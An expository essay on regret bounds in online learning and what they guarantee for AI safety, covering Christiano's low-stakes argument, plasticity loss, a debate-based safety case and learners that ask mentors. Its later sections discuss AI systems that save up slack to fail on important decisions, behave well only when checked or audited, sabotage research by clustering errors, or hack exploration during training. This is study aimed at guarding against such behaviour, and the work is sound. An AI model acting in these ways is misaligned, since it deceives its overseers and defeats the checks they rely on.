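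In competitive analysis, computer scientists who study online algorithms also allow any sequence of requests, but they usually compare costs by a ratio. Suppose a skier can rent skis for \$10 a day or buy them for \$100, and doesn't know how long the season will last. Renting for nine days and buying on the tenth never costs more than 1.9 times the best plan in hindsight, however long the season lasts. Buying skis also changes all later costs, whereas in prediction with experts, a forecaster's past guesses usually don't change the next problem. *Prediction, Learning, and Games* names this dependence on past decisions as a main reason why no general theory covered both fields.

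By the 1990s, machine learning researchers had made it a principle to make no assumptions. In *How to Use Expert Advice* (1997), Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues call this "the extreme position". They were struck by how many standard statistical results had much stronger worst-case counterparts than they had expected.

In *Gambling in a rigged casino* (1995), Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues extended this approach to bandits. In one of their examples, a computer picks a route for each packet it sends through a network and learns only that route's cost. A fixed distribution probably wouldn't describe these costs, and they thought it might be impossible to find the right statistical assumptions for some problems. Their adversary is adaptive and has unlimited computing power, and the only restriction is that rewards stay within a known range. Their first bound grew like $T^{2/3}$. For 10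 arms and 10,000 rounds, it allows regret of about 3,100, compared with 679 under the later analysis of Exp3.

### Who chooses first

All of this work replaces an assumption about the data with a worst case over the data. Write $A$ for the learner's algorithm. The best guarantee that any algorithm can offer over $T$ rounds is the minimax regret

$$V_T = \inf_{A}\ \sup_{\ell_1,\dots,\ell_T} R_T(A;\ell_1,\dots,\ell_T).$$

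The formula reads from left to right, so the designer picks $A$ before the adversary picks the losses. In *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, an algorithm is a list of functions, one per round, that turn everything the learner has seen into its next prediction. The weights, learning rate and memory are all part of $A$, which the designer picks, so the adversary chooses nothing inside the learner. In *Arbitrary Geometry* (Theory of Computing Report, 2026), Ben Recht says more casually that the decision maker's action has to be computable from "a few lines of code".

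The loss comes from outside the learner, but what it measures is fixed in advance. Perdomo and Recht, for example, start with the rule for scoring a forecaster and derive the forecasts from it. The learner in a regret theorem has no goal that could differ from the loss. It has only a rule for making predictions, and the designer uses the loss to measure how well that rule works.

Regret depends heavily on who commits first. If the adversary had to announce its sequence first, the designer could choose an algorithm that follows the best expert from the first round and has no regret. In general, as Wu and colleagues show, the value is at least as large when the designer commits first as when the adversary does. With two experts and 10,000 rounds, it is about 40 when the designer commits first and 0 when the adversary does.

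The gap closes if the adversary announces a random source instead of a fixed sequence. For a known class of experts, and under mild conditions that include a convex loss, *Prediction, Learning, and Games* proves that

$$\inf_A\,\sup_{y}\,R_T(A;y) \;=\; \sup_{Q}\,\inf_A\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}\big[R_T(A;y)\big],$$

where $y$ is a sequence of outcomes and $Q$ is a probability distribution over such sequences. On the right, the learner knows $Q$ and can use the best possible algorithm for it, yet the regret is the same. Cover's optimal adversary for two experts is such a source. It only tosses a fair coin, and a learner that knows this still has an expected regret of about 40 after 10,000 rounds.

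In reply to Steinhardt's essay, the blogger Stucchio objected that people in an adversarial world stop clicking on advertisements for a toy just to spite the advertiser, while people in the real world stop because the toy has gone out of fashion. The equation shows that, at least for prediction with full feedback, a source that doesn't react to the learner can be just as hard as a spiteful adversary. Stucchio still has a point, since most such sources are easier than the hardest one, and a learner built only for the worst case may do needlessly badly on them.

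Whether the experts' predictions fall under the supremum in the formula depends on what the designer knows. In the game that Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues study, the adversary picks every expert's prediction and the outcome, and the learner controls only its own prediction. But if the designer has the experts' code and can run it on any hypothetical history, the experts are a known part of the problem, and only the outcomes remain under the supremum. An expert that the designer can't inspect counts as part of the environment, even if it runs on the same computer as the learner.

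### The worst function that fits

The fear behind Yudkowsky's example of the smile maximizer has a different form. Suppose training produces a function $f$ from some set $\mathcal F$, and $f$ gives the right output $y_i$ on each of the $n$ training inputs $x_i$. Let $H(f)$ be the harm that $f$ does once it is in use. The two worst cases are then

$$\inf_A\ \sup_{\ell_1,\dots,\ell_T}\ R_T(A;\ell_1,\dots,\ell_T) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sup_{\substack{f\in\mathcal F\\ f(x_i)=y_i\ \text{for all } i}} H(f).$$

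In the first case, the learner is known and the data may be anything, whereas in the second only the data are known, and the learned function could be any function that agrees with them.

Without further assumptions, the second expression is uninformative. Suppose a system decides whether to open a valve using three sensors, each of which reads 0 or 1. The third sensor reads 1 when somebody is working in the pipe, and then the valve must stay shut. The training data cover all four combinations of readings without a worker but none of the four with one, so $2^4 = 16$ functions fit the data perfectly. One of them always keeps the valve shut when somebody is in the pipe, and another, which attains the supremum, always opens it. If the designer adds three of the missing combinations to the training data, two functions still fit, and one of them opens the valve on the last combination.

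More data help only if they cover nearly all possible readings. With 20 sensors, there are 1,048,576. A million different training examples leave 48,576 readings unseen, and some function that fits the examples is wrong on all of those. Assuming that new cases come from the same distribution as the training data, as batch learning does, isn't enough either. If the million examples are drawn independently, with all readings equally likely, some repeat and about 39 percent of readings never appear, so the worst function that fits the examples is wrong on about 39 percent of new cases. With 40 sensors and the same number of examples, it is wrong on more than 99.999 percent of new cases.

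This supremum depends only on the data and on $\mathcal F$, so it also has the same value for a good training method and a bad one. Perdomo and Recht similarly point out that no statistic of the bits seen so far in a string can show how reliably their average predicts the next bit.

The online worst-case guarantee is still informative for the same set of functions. Suppose a learner with 20 sensors remembers the right answer for each reading once it has seen that answer. If the right answers never change, it makes at most one mistake per distinct reading, whatever order the adversary chooses. Over 100 million rounds, its error rate is at most about 1 percent. This guarantee is possible because the learner finds out about each mistake and doesn't repeat it, and because the theorem concerns the number of mistakes rather than whether any occur.

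To make the second worst case informative, the designer has to rule out some of the fitting functions. One way is to shrink $\mathcal F$. For example, if $\mathcal F$ contains only thresholds on an interval, the fitting functions can disagree only in the gap around the cutoff. Another way is to use knowledge of how training picks among the fitting functions. A later section covers a few theorems that limit the harm even when neither approach is possible.

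### Why simple learners hid the gap

The second expression was never a concern with Hedge, because Hedge's learned state is a list of weights on experts. If the weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the learner follows the first expert 70 percent of the time, whether or not the input is familiar. The experts may behave strangely, but they are part of the environment in the theorem.

Linear models are nearly as transparent. Suppose the valve opens when a weighted sum of the three sensors exceeds a cutoff. The third sensor read 0 throughout training, so its weight can take any value without affecting the training loss. The worst linear function that fits the training data is therefore also disastrous. But the designer also knows that gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to that sensor's reading, so the third weight stays exactly where it started. If it started at 0, the trained system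 ignores the worker in the pipe. The designer can predict this danger before training, or see it in the weights afterwards, before anybody gets hurt.

A neural network with one hidden layer can represent any of the 256 functions of the three sensors. It needs one hidden unit for each reading on which the valve should open, tuned to respond to that reading alone. With three sensors, the designer can still check all eight outputs, but a black-and-white image of 32 by 32 pixels has $2^{1024}$ possible values, too many to check. The update rule still takes only a few lines of code, and the designer can print every weight it produces. But unlike a single zero, the weights of a large network don't show how it will treat untried inputs.

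Formally, gradient descent on a network is an algorithm $A$ like any other, with a definite regret on every sequence of losses. But the standard proof needs convex losses, so it gives no bound on that regret. The learned function isn't chosen by an opponent either. Given the data, the starting weights and the random numbers used in training, the algorithm produces one particular $f$, which may be harmless. The second worst case replaces this function with the worst one the designer can't rule out, so its supremum reflects how little the designer knows about $f$.

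### Is the placement only a convention?

The worst case over learned functions and the worst case over inputs may seem to be the same. If a learned function opens the valve on some reading while a worker is in the pipe, an adversary in the environment can send that reading. Choosing the worst function and then the worst input gives the same result as choosing them in the opposite order. A theorem that covers every environment must therefore cover the environments that expose bad functions.

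This is correct for a learner that has such a theorem and keeps updating. The learner that remembers right answers may start with the worst of the 16 functions and will still make at most one mistake on each reading. If training stops, however, an adversary can send the bad reading in every round, and regret grows linearly. The fault also shows up only when the valve opens on somebody, which the loss counts as a single mistake. The bound also depends on knowing what the learner does after the mistake. A learner that stores answers will fix that reading and leave the others unchanged. After a similar correction, a large network may keep the valve shut for every worker, or only for that reading, and the designer often can't say which in advance.

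A designer could also move the boundary in the other direction by treating an entire network as an expert and running Hedge on top of it. *Prediction, Learning, and Games* allows this, since an expert can be "a black box of unknown computational power". The opaque function is then part of the environment, and Hedge's bound holds whatever the network does. But the bound only compares Hedge with the best expert available. If all the experts are networks that learned from the same four readings, they may all open the valve when somebody is in the pipe, and Hedge can then open it too without incurring any regret.

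Placing the adversary outside the learner is partly a convention, since the designer can decide where the learner ends and the environment begins. But a regret theorem still needs an algorithm within the learner whose regret the designer can bound on every possible sequence. Hedge and gradient descent with convex losses have such bounds, but no one has one for a single large network that learns the whole task.

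## Does a regret bound restrain a learner that has the wrong objective?

If somebody did find a bound for such a network as good as Hedge's, the network's total loss over 10,000 rounds with 1,000 experts could exceed the best expert's by at most 186. Training might still have given the network an objective its designers didn't intend, and they would want to know how much harm the bound allows.

A regret bound restrains the network less than the same bound restrains Hedge, because Hedge's designer knows the whole algorithm. For example, once one expert is ahead of every other by 200 in total loss, Hedge gives the other 999 experts less than 0.04 percent of the weight combined. It does this on every question, because the weights don't depend on how important the question is. The network's designers would know only that its excess loss is at most 186 in total. As far as they could tell, the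 network might fail on the 186 most important questions even if the best expert gets them all right.

### Slack earned on trivia

The number of important failures can even exceed the bound. In the 2015 essay on Arbital, Christiano imagines a system called Predict that predicts at least as well as any strategy a human could carry out. Its designers know nothing else about it, so it may behave adversarially wherever the guarantee permits. It is also far better than humans at predicting some trivial detail. Each time it gets the detail right it gains a point over humans, and it can later lose that point by giving a completely wrong answer when someone relies on it for an important decision, without violating the guarantee.

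Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 predictions concern a detail that humans can guess no better than chance. The best human strategy gets 500 of them wrong and Predict gets them all right, so Predict's regret on them is −500. A bound of 186 on total regret then allows Predict 686 more errors than that strategy on the other 9,000 predictions. If only 600 of those matter, Predict can get all 600 wrong, and an auditor who adds up its losses will find a regret of 100, well within the bound.

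Christiano considers this behavior very unnatural, partly because a human could easily improve on it. A team that used Predict for the trivia and human judgment for the important decisions would make 600 fewer errors than Predict alone. Christiano proposes adding such teams to the comparison class, which could include every strategy that humans could carry out while consulting Predict, or every linear predictor that takes Predict's output as an extra input. Predict's regret against the team is 600, which exceeds a bound of 186, so the larger class rules this behavior out.

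The essay calls the repair "unsatisfying" but doesn't elaborate. The repair still allows 186 important failures, so if only 150 decisions matter, all of them could fail. The benchmark also depends on the system being judged, so the designers can't say in advance what level of performance it requires. And the team only works if somebody can tell which decisions are important. Designers who can do that could more simply run a separate copy of Hedge, a known algorithm, on those decisions. For 600 rounds its regret bound is about 46, and success on unimportant decisions can't offset regret on the important ones.

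### When no single decision matters much

A few hundred failures are tolerable if each one does little harm. In a 2021 essay, Christiano built a positive argument on this for low-stakes settings, where a small number of decisions can't do much damage before the designers retrain the system, so only its average behavior matters.

The formal version has three ingredients. Let $U_t(y)$ be the expected utility if the system outputs $y$ in round $t$ and then behaves as intended in every later round. Let $\rho$ be the largest possible difference $U_t(y) - U_t(y')$ between two outputs in the same round. And let $k$ be the latency, the number of rounds before the system can learn from a decision. Data from round $t$ can influence the decision in round $t + k$, but no earlier one. The goal is a total utility within

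$$O(\rho k\sqrt{T})$$

of what a model that always behaves as intended would achieve. The product $\rho k$ is the most damage that the system can do before retraining catches up with it.

To see where the goal comes from, let $y_t$ be the system's actual output and $y_t^*$ the output of the well-behaved model. Good decisions throughout would give a utility of $U_1(y_1^*)$, while the actual decisions give $U_T(y_T)$. By definition, $U_t(y_t)$ assumes good behavior from round $t + 1$ onward, so it equals $U_{t+1}(y_{t+1}^*)$. All the terms in between therefore cancel in the sum

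$$U_1(y_1^*) - U_T(y_T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[U_t(y_t^*) - U_t(y_t)\big].$$

Each term on the right compares two outputs in a single round. The total shortfall, including the long-term consequences of every decision, is therefore an ordinary regret with per-round losses of at most $\rho$. If the designers could compute $U_t$, the loss were convex, and the well-behaved model stayed fixed, online gradient descent would keep the sum to at most order $\rho\sqrt{T}$.

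That covers $k = 1$, and Christiano expects longer delays to work in much the same way. A simple construction in which $k$ copies of the learner take turns supports this, because each copy gets its feedback before it decides again. Each copy plays $T/k$ rounds and has regret of order $\rho\sqrt{T/k}$, so their total regret is of order $\rho\sqrt{kT}$, which is smaller than the goal.

Suppose no decision can cost more than \$10 and the system can learn from each decision 100 decisions later. Ignoring constants, the goal after a million decisions allows an average shortfall of \$1 per decision, and the construction with $k$ copies reduces this to \$0.10. After 10,000 decisions, the goal allows \$10 per decision, which guarantees nothing because no decision can cost more than that.

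Retraining also limits the cost of changes in the data. Suppose that the data change abruptly 20 times over a million decisions, and that after each change the system fails on 500 decisions in a row until retraining fixes it. These 10,000 failures cost \$100,000 in total, or an average of \$0.10 per decision. If the designers had stopped training and the first change came after 100,000 decisions, the system might fail on all of the remaining 900,000, at a cost of \$9 million.

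This argument doesn't depend on the learned objective. A system that behaved well only until it saw an opportunity would start to incur losses, and further training on those losses would change its behavior before the damage became serious. Christiano therefore thinks that in low-stakes settings the designers mainly have to find a good loss. Even in such settings, things can go badly wrong through thousands of small steps if people can't understand what AI systems are doing.

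The argument needs four conditions:

- The loss measures the harm truthfully.
- No single decision can do much harm. (The next section covers mistakes that are irreversible.)
- Retraining continues for as long as the system is in use.
- Training can find a good model.

### Regret that falls due after deployment

Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI alignment, questioned Christiano about the third condition. A bound of order $\sqrt{T}$ limits total regret, so Dai suggested that a system that had incurred all the regret the bound allows during training could incur almost none in deployment. Christiano replied that this is "extremely infeasible" because the designers would have to know the exact bound and find every mistake the model could make.

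Dai then asked what such a bound is good for, since a system whose regret is 1,000 below the limit could answer the next 1,000 questions wrongly without violating it. Christiano agreed, and said that getting a guaranteed good answer would take 1,001 attempts, probably still a tiny fraction of the training time. This makes sense for the task they were discussing, in which one model searches for flaws in another, because a search can fail 1,000 times and still be useful if it succeeds once. It makes less sense for a system that acts in the world, because each wrong answer is a wrong action.

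Predict makes Dai's problem worse. A system that outperforms its benchmark during training has negative regret, so it can then incur more regret during deployment than the bound allows in total, without violating the bound.

Dai also worried about speed. If a system incurs regret after deployment, people have to supply the corrections, and they may be far slower than the AI systems they are correcting. Developers would then have to hold their systems back or go ahead with too little feedback. Christiano conceded that any machine learning system can incur regret after deployment, but hoped to break hard questions into pieces so simple that the part of the system that learns from humans would stay reliable on any input. Christiano thought there was a better than even chance of achieving this or removing the human altogether, provided the overall scheme works at all.

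### Does retraining continue?

Most deployed models don't satisfy the third condition literally. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, observe that developers freeze the weights of large language models before release. When a lot of new data arrives, developers usually discard the old network and train a new one from scratch, which can cost millions of dollars.

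Releasing a new model is a kind of retraining, but with a long latency. Suppose a model makes a million decisions a day and its developer replaces it every 90 days. Then $k$ is 90 million, and even if no decision can cost more than \$10, the model could do \$900 million of damage before it is replaced. The bound $\rho k\sqrt{T}$ only becomes smaller than the trivial bound $\rho T$ after $k^2$ decisions, which would take 22 million years. Even with the sharper bound of $\rho\sqrt{kT}$, the bound on the average shortfall would take about 25 years to fall to a tenth of $\rho$. Latency is measured in decisions rather than days, so a popular model can be high-stakes even if each of its decisions is minor.

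Continued training doesn't guarantee continued learning. Dohare and colleagues took the 1,000 image categories of ImageNet, a standard dataset, and trained networks to tell two categories apart, then another two, and so on. Later pairs were no harder than early ones. The networks classified up to 88 percent of test images correctly on early pairs, but by the 2,000th pair they did about as well as a linear network or worse. In another experiment, a simulated ant-like robot learned to walk in surroundings that never changed. Its performance collapsed after about 3 million steps, and after 20 million it failed in every attempt.

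Christiano acknowledged in 2021 that nobody can prove a regret bound for neural networks, but he expected them to behave as if they had one and thought the experiments at the time were broadly consistent with this. These results count against that expectation for standard training methods. But Dohare and colleagues kept the networks learning, apparently indefinitely, by resetting a tiny share of little-used units at each step. Penalizing large weights also helped, and networks trained this way were still improving after 5,000 pairs.

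Language models show a milder form of the problem. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models of 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in rotation, 5 billion tokens at a time. After each full rotation, they copied the model and measured how quickly the copy learned Vietnamese. Every model learned Vietnamese more slowly after enough training, although the slowdown was fairly small and larger models got faster at first. The slowdown also appeared in the three smallest models they tested on a constant mixture of all eight languages. These models already used weight decay, a close relative of the penalty on large weights.

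According to their fit, doubling a model's size delays the start of the decline by a factor of about 1.8. The fit predicts a decline after 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters and after about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. The larger model is 22 times the size of the largest one they trained, so that figure is quite uncertain. But if it's roughly right, a system that trains throughout its deployment would eventually need some remedy of this kind.

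### Can training find a good model?

A regret bound is reassuring only if the comparison class contains a good model, and for a neural network it also matters whether gradient descent can find that model. Christiano argues that a failure of gradient descent to find the best possible network hurts well-behaved and badly behaved models alike, so the relevant benchmark is the "best learnable model". The designers then have to show that a well-behaved model isn't much harder to find than a badly behaved one with the same abilities.

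Researchers have also measured regret directly by having language models play the experts game. The weights stay frozen in these tests, so the model adapts only by reading the history of losses in its prompt. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, tested GPT-4 and several other models of that period. On random losses and on losses that followed a trend, regret usually grew more slowly than the number of rounds $T$, and GPT-4 sometimes did better than Hedge-like algorithms. The newer GPT-4o played 500-round games with random losses, seeing only a running total for each action. Its regret grew roughly like $T^{0.85}$, compared with about $T^{0.6}$ for a version of Hedge. At those rates, a game 20 times as long would multiply GPT-4o's regret by about 13 and Hedge's by about 6.

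GPT-4 did worse against an adversary. In one test, it output probabilities for two actions, and the environment then gave a loss of 10 to the more likely action and 0 to the other. A learner that always puts 80 percent on one action has linear regret in this game. Hedge avoids linear regret by keeping its probabilities close to one half. Park and colleagues could not rule out that GPT-4's regret was linear in this test, or on a noisy sequence in which the better action alternated.

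Newer models are much stronger, but little evidence has been published on their regret. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models make the best decision given simple statistical data. GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning had zero regret on the simplest tasks, though it made sizable errors with reasoning turned off. Regret here means the loss from a suboptimal decision on ordinary data, so the result doesn't show how models handle adversarial sequences. On online decision problems, *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) concludes from recent work that language models without special training still struggle even in simple cases.

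There is a theoretical reason not to expect low regret from ordinary training. *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (Mohri, Sanford and colleagues, 2026) studies a decision maker who uses a trained model to predict an opponent's next move and picks the best reply. If the predictions are accurate and the opponent behaves like the training data, expected regret is at most zero. But the best reply is deterministic, so in some games an adversary can force linear regret. Adding noise to the replies helps with some predictors, including one that just counts past moves, but not with all.

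Mohri and colleagues also prove that every predictor that can see the whole history has a low-regret counterpart that assigns nearly the same probability to every possible set of sequences, with an exponentially small difference. Designers can therefore add the guarantee with almost no loss of accuracy. However, no realistic amount of testing on ordinary data could distinguish the two predictors, so good performance on that data gives almost no information about regret against an adversary. If a predictor sees only a limited number of recent moves, a low-regret counterpart may not exist unless the counterpart can look further back.

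### Does the loss measure the harm?

Even a perfect regret bound applies only to measured losses. Christiano's argument uses $U_t$, the true long-term value of each output, which nobody can compute. Whether a decision was right may depend on facts that emerge years later, so the designers have to judge it instead by what they know at the time.

The essay on Arbital describes a related problem with questions that people can't answer. If designers train a system only on questions they can answer, it may learn to give either the correct answer or the answer people would give. These answers are the same on all the training questions, and no later feedback distinguishes them. A system that always gives people's answers could have zero measured regret while being wrong on every question where people are wrong.

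A system may also behave differently when it judges that someone is checking. Schoen and colleagues (2025) studied covert actions, in which a model hides or distorts relevant information. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), they found that reasoning about being evaluated made the models take fewer covert actions. Training against such behavior might therefore look more successful than it was. But Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) found that explicit reasoning about a test had little effect on the benchmark behavior of open-weight models. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study in which the effect of test awareness varied in both size and direction across models.

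Any such effect matters a great deal if the designers check only some of the decisions. Suppose they check a random 1 percent after the system has acted. If the system misbehaves 500 times, the chance that the checks miss every case is about 0.7 percent. Dividing each measured loss by 0.01, as Exp3 does with its own probabilities, and adding the results gives an unbiased estimate of the total loss. But a system that can tell in advance which decisions will be checked can behave well on exactly those. Over a million decisions, its measured regret may then be zero while 990,000 decisions are as bad as the system can make them. Users who lie can also corrupt the measurement, as a later section discusses.

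### A safety case that budgets for errors

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, try to meet these conditions by design. In a safety case, developers set out their reasons and evidence for believing that a system will be safe where they plan to use it. Their case covers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The agent works in an offline datacenter for perhaps 12 hours and sends back a paper, and the company then resets the datacenter. This setup limits the harm the agent can do in one run.

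To obtain a truthful loss, the company trains the agent through debate. One AI system defends an answer, another looks for flaws, and a model that imitates human judges decides who wins. The safety case makes four claims:

1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. A system that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction $\varepsilon'$ of cases.
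3. Its error rate stays below a slightly higher level $\varepsilon$ during deployment.
4. Errors at that rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

Online learning supports the third claim. Debates evaluate every action the agent takes, and the company retrains it every $k$ steps on the same reward as before. There is no separate period in which good behavior stops counting, so an agent that was only pretending to be honest would soon incur losses. Buhl and colleagues build on Christiano's definition of low stakes, and for their setting they suggest a regret bound of

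$$O(\rho k\sqrt{T} + \rho\,\varepsilon' T).$$

The second term arises because the loss is imperfect, and it grows linearly in $T$. With the earlier figures of $\rho = \$10$ and $k = 100$, and an error rate of 1 percent, it adds \$0.10 per decision. The two terms are equal after 100 million decisions. From then on, most of the harm the bound allows comes from errors that the debates don't catch and that more training of the same kind can't remove.

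For the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues treat each of these errors as if a maximally competent adversary had chosen it, and ask how many bad actions, $Z$, successful sabotage would require. This allows directly for a wrong objective, because they only need to show that the agent can't take $Z$ bad actions in one run, whatever it is pursuing.

This is less reassuring if errors cluster. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, the error rate is 1 percent and sabotage takes 50 bad actions. If errors were independent, the chance of 50 or more in one run would be less than one in a quadrillion. But an agent that wants to sabotage the research has reason to concentrate its errors in one run. If we know only that a run contains ten errors on average, the chance of 50 or more could be as high as 20 percent. The company can lower this chance by retraining within a run, and by using a paper only if it survives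 several further debates. However, a paper that exploits a systematic weakness in the judge might survive them all.

The first claim has the largest gap. An agent might deliberately avoid some strategies during training so that training never reinforces them, a problem called exploration hacking. The designers would need evidence that the agent isn't passing up large rewards, and Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to get it. They also worry that human judges may make systematic mistakes, and that the agent could become more capable during deployment and need fewer actions to do harm. Loss of plasticity would also threaten the third claim, since online training only corrects an agent that can still learn.

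*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases more generally for not adequately addressing how risks develop over a system's whole life. Buhl and colleagues plan for training throughout deployment, but they describe their overall argument as "not strong with current techniques". It also fails by design if a few actions can cause a disaster, because retraining comes too late to prevent the harm and even a very low error rate may be too high.

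## Can a guarantee survive when one mistake is irreversible?

A surgical robot can kill a patient and still have sublinear regret because, as with Russell's chicken, one fatal round barely affects the average. Giving a death a larger loss doesn't help, because Hedge's regret bound grows in proportion to the largest possible loss. If a death is a million times as bad as an ordinary mistake, then with 1,000 experts and 10,000 operations the bound rises from 186 ordinary mistakes to 186 million, which is equivalent to 186 deaths.

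A mistake can also ruin every later round. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) calls a state a trap if entering it forces linear regret. In one example, action $a$ earns a reward of 1 in every round, while action $b$ leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In a second environment, $a$ and $b$ swap roles. As with policy regret against an adversary with unlimited memory, the learner must make an irreversible choice before it knows which option is right, so no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret in both environments.

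Theorists usually avoid this problem by assuming that there are no traps or that the environment resets after each episode. Some instead compare the learner with a better policy only from its current state onward. A trapped learner then has no regret, because no action would help. Kosoy notes that algorithms built for such guarantees in sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

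### Asking a mentor

A learner that can't safely try an action has to learn about it some other way. Steinhardt suggested in 2014 that an AI system could have an action for querying its programmers. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) works out what a learner can guarantee if it can ask a trusted mentor to show what the mentor would do with the current input.

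In round $t$, the learner sees an input $x_t$ and either picks an action $y_t$ or asks the mentor and does the same. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs is therefore the probability of getting through all $T$ rounds safely. If $\pi^m(x)$ is the mentor's action on input $x$, the learner's regret is

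$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t).$$

The learner never observes the payoffs, since people normally see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's actions.

A small average risk per round isn't enough. Suppose the mentor is perfectly safe and the learner has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in each round. The learner's chance of getting through 10,000 rounds without one is $0.9999^{10{,}000}$, or about 37 percent. To keep the total risk over those rounds below 1 percent, the average risk per round must be at most about one in a million. Plaut and colleagues therefore aim for subconstant regret, which means that total regret, not just average regret, goes to zero as $T$ grows.

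Risk accumulates from round to round, but the guarantee can still hold because the learner knows $T$ in advance and can be more careful from the start if the game is longer. A learner that has to survive a million rounds takes less risk in its first 1,000 than one that has to survive only those 1,000.

The mentor's answers also have to be useful for new inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalization, which means that for some constant $L$ and any two inputs $x$ and $x'$,

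$$|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))| \le L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

If the mentor has already handled a similar input, repeating the mentor's action is almost as safe as asking. With $L = 1$ and inputs 0.01 apart, repeating the action adds at most 1 percentage point of risk.

This assumption isn't enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of queries is sublinear, worst-case regret approaches 1. The learner must either keep asking the mentor or almost certainly cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. In their construction, the inputs are random points between 0 and 1, an interval divided into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and the learner can't infer which is safe from the mentor's answers in other sections.

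Suppose there are a million rounds and 10,000 sections, and $L = 1$. The wrong action has an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000 per round. If the learner asks 1,000 times, it can identify the safe action in at most 1,000 sections and has to guess in the rest. If it guesses wrong half the time, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

The construction needs a class of possible mentors that gets more complex as $T$ grows. If the mentor's policy instead comes from a class that is learnable in the ordinary online sense, regret and the rate of queries can both go to zero. The class must have finite Littlestone dimension, or finite VC dimension if the adversary is smoothed, and the learner must know the class. The algorithm runs Hedge on a finite set of policies that approximates the class:

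1. With a small fixed probability, ask the mentor and lower the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
2. Otherwise, draw a policy according to the weights and see which action it recommends.
3. If the mentor took that action on a sufficiently similar earlier input, take it.
4. If not, ask the mentor and store the answer.

Hedge limits the number of mistakes, meaning rounds in which the learner and the mentor would act differently, and the similarity check limits the harm from each one. If each input is a list of $n$ numbers, and we ignore constants and logarithms, the learner makes about $T^{1/(2n+1)}$ mistakes that each add at most $T^{-2/(2n+1)}$ to the risk. Multiplying these gives regret of order $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$.

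For $n = 1$ and a million rounds, that is 100 mistakes, each with a risk of 1 in 10,000, for a total risk of 1 percent. The learner asks the mentor in about 10 percent of rounds. Over a billion rounds, the total risk falls to 0.1 percent, and the learner asks in about 3 percent of rounds.

The guarantee is much weaker for more complicated inputs. For $n = 10$ and a million rounds, the same formulas give an upper bound of 52 percent on the risk and 72 percent on the share of rounds with queries. The risk bound falls to 1 percent only for games of about $10^{42}$ rounds. The method also takes a lot of computation. Even with $n = 1$, a class of VC dimension 10 may require Hedge to keep weights for about $10^{56}$ policies over a million rounds.

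### Earning rewards as well as avoiding disaster

A learner that only avoids catastrophe may not be very useful. The 2024 paper left open whether a learner could also earn high rewards when some actions are irreversible and nothing resets. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues proved that it could in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025).

Regret is now the mentor's expected total reward minus the learner's when both start from the same state and each then follows its own trajectory. If the learner falls into a trap, its regret therefore includes all the rewards the mentor would have gone on to receive, much as it would under policy regret.

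The proof shows that the learner's earlier guarantee implies the new one. Since the learner never sees payoffs, its behavior satisfies the catastrophe bound for every payoff function that local generalization allows. It follows that the learner's chance of being in any given set of bad states exceeds the mentor's by at most $R$, the bound on total added risk. Being in a bad state lowers reward by at most 1 per round, so total reward regret is at most $(T+1)R$. If the total added risk goes to zero, so does the average loss of reward.

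Regret and the number of queries both grow like $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, again ignoring constants and logarithms. Over a million rounds, this rate comes to about 3 percent of rounds for $n = 1$ and 53 percent for $n = 10$. Plaut and colleagues call these bounds "only barely sublinear" when $n$ is large. They suggest that a set of earlier examples would help, because the learner currently has to explore the whole space through queries.

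A mentor may not be available, so *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) lets the learner abstain instead. Abstaining earns 0, while acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The learner starts with a policy that works on familiar inputs, and its reward changes gradually as inputs become less familiar.

Their algorithm abstains on any input farther than $\ln T$ from the familiar ones. It divides the remaining region into small cubes and acts in each one until it has evidence that acting there is harmful, so it learns from mistakes that are harmful but tolerable. Its regret is sublinear when inputs are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. But for $n = 1$ and a million rounds, the main term of the bound is about 1.9 million, ignoring constants, while a learner that always abstained would have a regret of at most a million. No algorithm can guarantee sublinear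 regret if all inputs are extremely unfamiliar. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no mistake in their model is truly irrecoverable, since the learner can make up for any loss in a long enough game.

### Asking when plausible models disagree

A Bayesian learner assigns probabilities to a list of hypotheses and asks when the plausible ones disagree, so it doesn't need to measure distances.

Kosoy's learner has a finite list of hypotheses about its environment and its advisor. The advisor must never enter a trap and must choose the best action with at least a small probability in every state. The learner samples a hypothesis and follows the best plan under it for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action must be safe; otherwise, the learner lets the advisor act.

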